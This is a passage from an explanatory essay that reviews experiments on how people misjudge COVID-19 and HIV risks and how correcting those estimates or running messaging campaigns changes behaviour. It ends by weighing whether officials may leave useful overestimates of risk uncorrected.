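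She may also care about the people she could infect. In that case her decision depends on how dangerous she thinks the virus is for them, and she can be wrong about that too.

### Correcting young people's estimates

*Socially Optimal Mistakes?* (Abel, Byker and Carpenter, 2020) tested whether correcting inflated estimates makes people do less for others. The researchers recruited 928 Americans through Mechanical Turk between 19 and 22 March 2020, and 387 more in late May. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 infected people would die, both at their own age and in six age groups. The study therefore concerns fatality risk rather than infection risk, and fatality risk affects the harm in the model.

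In March, participants put the fatality risk for people under 40 at 1.4% on average, about seven times the 0.2% in the Chinese data that the researchers used. They put their own risk at 3.4%, although their average age was 37. For people over 80, the real figure was 14.8%, but the average estimate was 11.8% and the median was below 7.4%. Participants raised their estimates with age almost in a straight line, while the real risk climbs more and more steeply. The youngest participants gave the highest estimates, although their real risk was the lowest.

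The May survey tested whether mental shortcuts contributed to these errors. Some participants followed a picture of a virus around a grid while answering, and they gave higher estimates for every age group. Abel and colleagues see this as a sign that people judge the risk by how easily examples come to mind (availability), because distracted people rely more on shortcuts. But distraction also makes people answer carelessly, which raises the average estimate for any small risk. Asking participants to think of someone who had died had no clear effect on their estimates, though those who had lost a friend or relative gave much higher estimates of their own risk.

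In the main experiment, in March, participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group learned the fatality risk for their own age group, two also learned the risk for older people, and the fourth learned neither. Everyone could then watch two CDC videos and donate some of a 50-cent bonus to the agency's emergency fund.

| Outcome | Told their own risk | Told their own and older people's risk |
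|---|---|---|
| Finished a 36-second video on protecting oneself | No effect | No effect |
| Finished a 145-second video on protecting older people | 9 points lower | No effect |
| Donated something | No effect | 6.6 points higher (p = 0.09) |
| Said they would cancel a dinner party | No effect | Less likely |
| Said they would wear a mask or pay more tax for sick leave | No effect | No effect |

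Learning only their own risk made people less interested in protecting older people, a result that worried the researchers. People may have assumed that if their own risk was lower than they had thought, everyone's was. In the May survey, the typical participant who learned only the risk at their own age also lowered their estimate for older people, which was already too low. If this explains the result, the figure corrected people's beliefs about their own risk but worsened their beliefs about older people's, without making them more selfish. Giving people the risk for older people as well reversed this effect.

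Two groups learned about the risk to older people. One group saw a general figure, while people in the other named someone over 70 to whom they felt close and then saw the figure for that person's age. Compared with people who learned only their own risk, those who saw the general figure were 4.9 percentage points more likely to finish the video on older people, and those who named someone were 10.4 points more likely. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

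Overall, this is weak evidence that correcting people's estimates makes them careless. Finishing a video is a poor measure of whether someone protects anyone, and participants were just as willing to learn how to protect themselves. The model predicts that those who had overestimated their risk the most would cut back the most, but they did not. People who learned how dangerous the virus was for the old also became less willing to cancel a dinner party, which is hard to explain under any theory.

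One reason for the weak response is that people only partly adjusted their beliefs to the figures. In May, people who had seen the 0.2% figure for the under-40s still put that risk at just under 2% on average, compared with 4% among those who had not seen it yet. Only 7% of participants said the information wasn't credible, but 43% said it was about what they had thought. Many apparently regard both 0.2% and 2% as "low". Some also misjudged whether the figure was above or below their own estimate. Of those who saw only their own age group's risk and called it higher than expected, 72% had started with an estimate that was too high.

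Participants who felt the risk was higher than they had thought donated more and watched more of the videos. Abel and colleagues conclude that people respond to their impression of a figure more than to the figure itself. However, they compared these participants with everyone in the uninformed group, so the difference may arise only because people who find such figures alarming are already more anxious or generous.

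### When a higher estimate discourages people

People can also give up precautions because they think the virus is unavoidable. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) tested this with 3,610 Americans and Britons between 26 and 29 March 2020. They randomly assigned participants to read that a person with the virus infects two others on average, to read that the number is five, or to read neither figure. Both figures came from real studies, and estimates at the time ranged from one to six.

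People who read neither figure estimated, on average, that one patient infects 28.7 others. The average estimate was about 26 among those who read "five" and about 21 among those who read "two". The most common answers in these two groups were five and two, respectively, so it was common to accept the figure, but other people gave much higher estimates.

Participants then said how likely they were to take three precautions. Those who had read the higher figure were slightly less willing:

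| Precaution | Willing to take it next week, among people told "two" | Difference among people told "five", next week | Difference, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid people at high risk | 93.2% | −2.3 points* | −2.6 points* |
| Wash hands frequently | 98.1% | −0.6 points | −1.3 points* |
| Work from home | 46.5% | −2.8 points | −1.9 points |

*Statistically significant.

The average beliefs of the two groups differed by about five people. Dividing 2.6 points by five gives the researchers' main estimate, that expecting a patient to infect one more person makes someone about 0.5 percentage points less willing to avoid people at high risk. They call this the fatalism effect. They left out the people who read neither figure, because reading about contagion at all might affect what people say they will do.

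Their explanation is that a very contagious virus makes precautions seem pointless. Let p be the chance that a woman catches it even if she stays at home, for example while buying food, and q the chance that her friends would infect her if she went out. If the two risks are independent, her total risk when she goes out is p + q − pq. Going out therefore adds

(p + q − pq) − p = q × (1 − p).

The factor (1 − p) is there because meeting friends adds nothing if she would have caught the virus anyway. If she thinks the two risks are equal, the added risk first rises and then falls:

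| Risk at home (p) | Risk from friends (q) | Total risk if she goes out | Risk added by going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 9% |

In this case, a higher estimate discourages her only once she puts her total risk above 75%. This can happen at a lower total risk if she mainly raises her estimate of the risk at home. If p goes from 10% to 40% while q goes only from 20% to 22%, the risk added by going out falls from 18% to about 13%, although her total risk is only 53%.

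The model shows that fatalism can be rational, but the experiment gives only weak support for this explanation. The researchers didn't ask participants how likely they thought they were to catch the virus. Under the model, fatalism should be concentrated among people with very high estimates, but splitting the sample by starting beliefs left groups too small to show this. People who read the higher figure also became less optimistic about their own future, so they may have been discouraged without calculating anything. The results were differences of only one to three points in what people said they would do, and nearly everyone said they would wash their hands and avoid people at high risk.

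In this model, fatalism can come from beliefs about the risk of infection but not from beliefs about how deadly the virus is. A higher fatality risk makes every avoided infection more valuable, so correcting an overestimate of it can only weaken the case for precautions, whereas correcting an overestimate of infection risk can weaken or strengthen that case. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, even though correction seemed to make people less careful in one and more careful in the other.

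### HIV in Malawi

Better evidence of fatalism comes from a study of HIV that measured reported behaviour instead of intentions. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, interviewed 1,292 adults in 70 villages in southern Malawi twice in 2012, one to four months apart. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, interviewers explained that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year, or roughly 1 in 1,000 for each act. In the other villages, people put the annual risk at 91% and the risk of a single act at 74%. The information lowered these estimates by 38 and 37 percentage points.

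Suppose a man has had four exposures to HIV and thinks each carried a 90% risk of infection. He believes he is 99.99% likely to have the virus (1 − 0.1⁴), so one more exposure would add only 0.009 percentage points. If he learns that the risk is 1 in 1,000, he will conclude that he is probably uninfected and that another exposure would add about 0.1 points. Learning that the virus is much harder to catch therefore makes his estimate of the added risk from another exposure about 11 times as high.

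The results broadly fit this account. The information increased sexual activity by about 15% on average among the 90% of people with lower starting estimates, but reduced it by about half among the 10% with the highest estimates. Across both groups, the average effect was a slight increase. Kerwin suggests on a World Bank blog that such opposite responses may explain why people in Malawi, where more than one in ten had HIV, used condoms for only 12% of sex acts.

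The finding is based on one-tenth of the sample and on what people told interviewers about their sex lives. Kerwin assigned the information at random but not the starting beliefs. The people with the highest estimates were older and had been sexually active for longer, though he adjusted for many such differences. The pattern also depended more on how common people thought HIV was than on how easily they thought it spread, which fits the theory less well.

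COVID-19 gives people less reason to be fatalistic than HIV does. HIV is incurable and can go unnoticed for years, so someone who thinks she already has it sees little reason to protect herself. Most people recover from COVID-19 within weeks and can catch it again, so they still have a reason to avoid it. Even someone who was sure in 2020 that she would eventually catch it had a reason to delay infection, because treatment might improve and a vaccine might arrive.

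Another experiment in Malawi shows how hard it is to predict what people will conclude from an accurate fact. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) gave adults aged 45 and over information about survival, which people there tend to underestimate. A year later, those who had received it were taking fewer sexual risks, mainly because they now expected people with HIV to live longer and therefore more potential partners to be infected.

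### Campaigns without risk figures

Officials may be able to change people's behaviour without changing their estimates of risk. In May 2020 the government of West Bengal and a telephone company sent text messages to about 28 million people. About 25 million of them got a link to a short video by Abhijit Banerjee, a well-known economist from the region who had won the Nobel prize the year before. The other three million got a link to a government website. Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues compared postcode areas that had been randomly assigned different links in *Can a Trusted Messenger Change Behavior when Information is Plentiful?*

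Local health workers in the areas with the video received 81% more reports of fever within days. This was too soon for the video to have affected infections, so people must have become more willing to report symptoms. In a survey of current and former village council members, the share who had recently travelled outside their village was 7.4 percentage points lower in these areas, and reported handwashing after trips was 4.7 points higher. Mask use rose by about two points, although the videos didn't mention masks.

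People can't have learned much that was new from the video, because respondents in the region said they had heard about the importance of distancing about 20 times in the previous two days. The researchers made eight versions, some stressing the danger to the viewer and others the danger to everyone, and detected no difference between their effects. A reminder from a trusted person may have mattered more than the argument, though the study could have missed modest differences.

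It is less clear how the campaign worked. Only about 1.1% of recipients opened the video, so viewers alone can't account for a 4.7-point rise in handwashing. The rise was also larger among customers of other telephone companies, who hadn't received the message, than among those who had. The researchers think the message spread by word of mouth, but people in the campaign areas reported fewer conversations about COVID-19. Some of the survey results may be due to chance.

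An American trial of Facebook advertisements also measured infections. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020, doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos urging people to stay at home. At Thanksgiving they told viewers that "the best way to show your love is to stay home" and gave no risk figures. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, showed the videos in randomly chosen postcode areas in 13 states, covering three-quarters of the areas in some counties and one-quarter in others. The advertisements reached about 12 million users at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas.

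In the counties with more advertising, people travelled about one percentage point less in the three days before each holiday, relative to February 2020, but they were just as likely to leave home on the holiday itself. In the two weeks starting five days after the holidays, confirmed cases were 3.5% lower in the targeted areas than in the others (interval 0.7% to 6.2%). The researchers found no difference in effect between Republican and Democratic counties, although they left 60 very rural, heavily Republican counties out of the Christmas campaign in case it backfired.

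A fall of 3.5% is small for any one person but substantial for a cheap advertisement shown to millions. Both campaigns changed behaviour without telling people how likely they were to be infected. But neither measured perceived infection risk, so the videos may have made infection seem more likely or more frightening.

### Facts that change what people want

Accurate information can also affect which policies people support, even if their beliefs about the policies' effects hardly change. *Policy Views in a Pandemic* (Hayashi, Morikawa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,600 Japanese adults in February 2024. Most respondents read one true statement with a chart. Some learned that deaths from COVID-19 had increased over time or that one in seven patients had symptoms for more than two months. Others learned that suicides had risen or that the economy had recovered slowly. Everyone then said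 how the government should balance infection control against social and economic life in a future pandemic, and how long emergency restrictions should last.

Bad news about infections increased support for strict and long restrictions, and bad news about the economy or society increased support for keeping things open. Good news generally had less influence. In a further experiment, the news worked mainly by changing how much people cared about each outcome, and much less by changing how much economic harm they thought it took to prevent infections. The effects had disappeared when respondents answered again two weeks later.

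Someone who reads only about deaths from the disease and someone who reads only about suicides may both be accurately informed and still want opposite policies. An official can therefore influence the public by choosing which true statements to publish.

### Is it right to leave a useful error alone?

The argument for leaving some overestimates uncorrected is that correcting them can harm other people. In the invented example, the woman misses a few parties because of her mistake, but it protects two older people who have no say in whether she goes out. An official who corrects it gives her a small benefit and exposes them to a larger risk. He can leave it uncorrected without lying, by spending his limited time on other messages. The argument is strongest for young adults, who overestimated their fatality risk the most and whose precautions mainly protected other people.

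The argument for leaving inflated estimates uncorrected holds only if they make people more careful and no honest alternative would work as well. People with higher estimates do take somewhat more precautions, but that doesn't show that lowering their estimates would make them stop. Users of the Event Risk Tool who learned that they had overestimated the risk became no more willing to attend events. The best support for the argument comes from the experiment by Abel and colleagues, in which people who learned their own risk became less interested in protecting older people. But the experiment also suggests that publishing the risk for older people alongside the risk for the young could be an honest alternative.

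Opponents object that when officials rely on a person's mistake about her risk, they take a decision away from her. She can't properly weigh visiting her dying father or attending a funeral against a risk she has misjudged by a factor of ten. If society needs her to stay at home, the government can ask her to do it for others, or pass a law that she can criticise and vote against. She can't object to a sacrifice she doesn't know she is making. The objection applies even if the mistake saves lives, though someone who gives more weight to those lives may not find it decisive.

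Evidence that people respond little to figures weakens both the case for correcting overestimates of risk and the case for leaving them alone. If a correct figure hardly changes what people do, correcting an overestimate frees few people from needless sacrifices, and leaving it uncorrected protects few others.

A more practical objection is that overestimating the risk can also lead people to take harmful precautions. In Bates's account of the dinner party experiment, Sinclair warns that staying at home too much can damage people's mental health and finances. Missing medical care can be worse. Suppose a man has chest pain, and hospital treatment would lower his chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points. If he thinks he has a 20% chance of being infected during the visit and a 10% chance of dying if infected, he expects the visit to add 2 points to his chance of dying, so he stays at home.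 If both risks are really 1%, the visit would have added only 0.01 points.

In a CDC survey in late June 2020, 41% of American adults said they had delayed or avoided medical care because of concerns about COVID-19, and 12% had avoided urgent or emergency care. The survey doesn't show how many of them had overestimated the risk. Some may have had good reason to postpone a routine appointment, or may have wanted to spare busy hospitals. But if officials don't correct an inflated estimate, they can't choose which decisions it affects, and it may keep people from seeking medical care as well as from going to parties.

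Officials who knowingly leave a public mistake uncorrected may also lose trust if people find out. The public might then ignore an accurate warning in the next outbreak. In Rafkin and colleagues' experiment, a reminder that the president had played down the virus reduced trust, but people may judge silence less harshly or never notice it. None of these studies tested how people react when they learn that officials let them stay too afraid.
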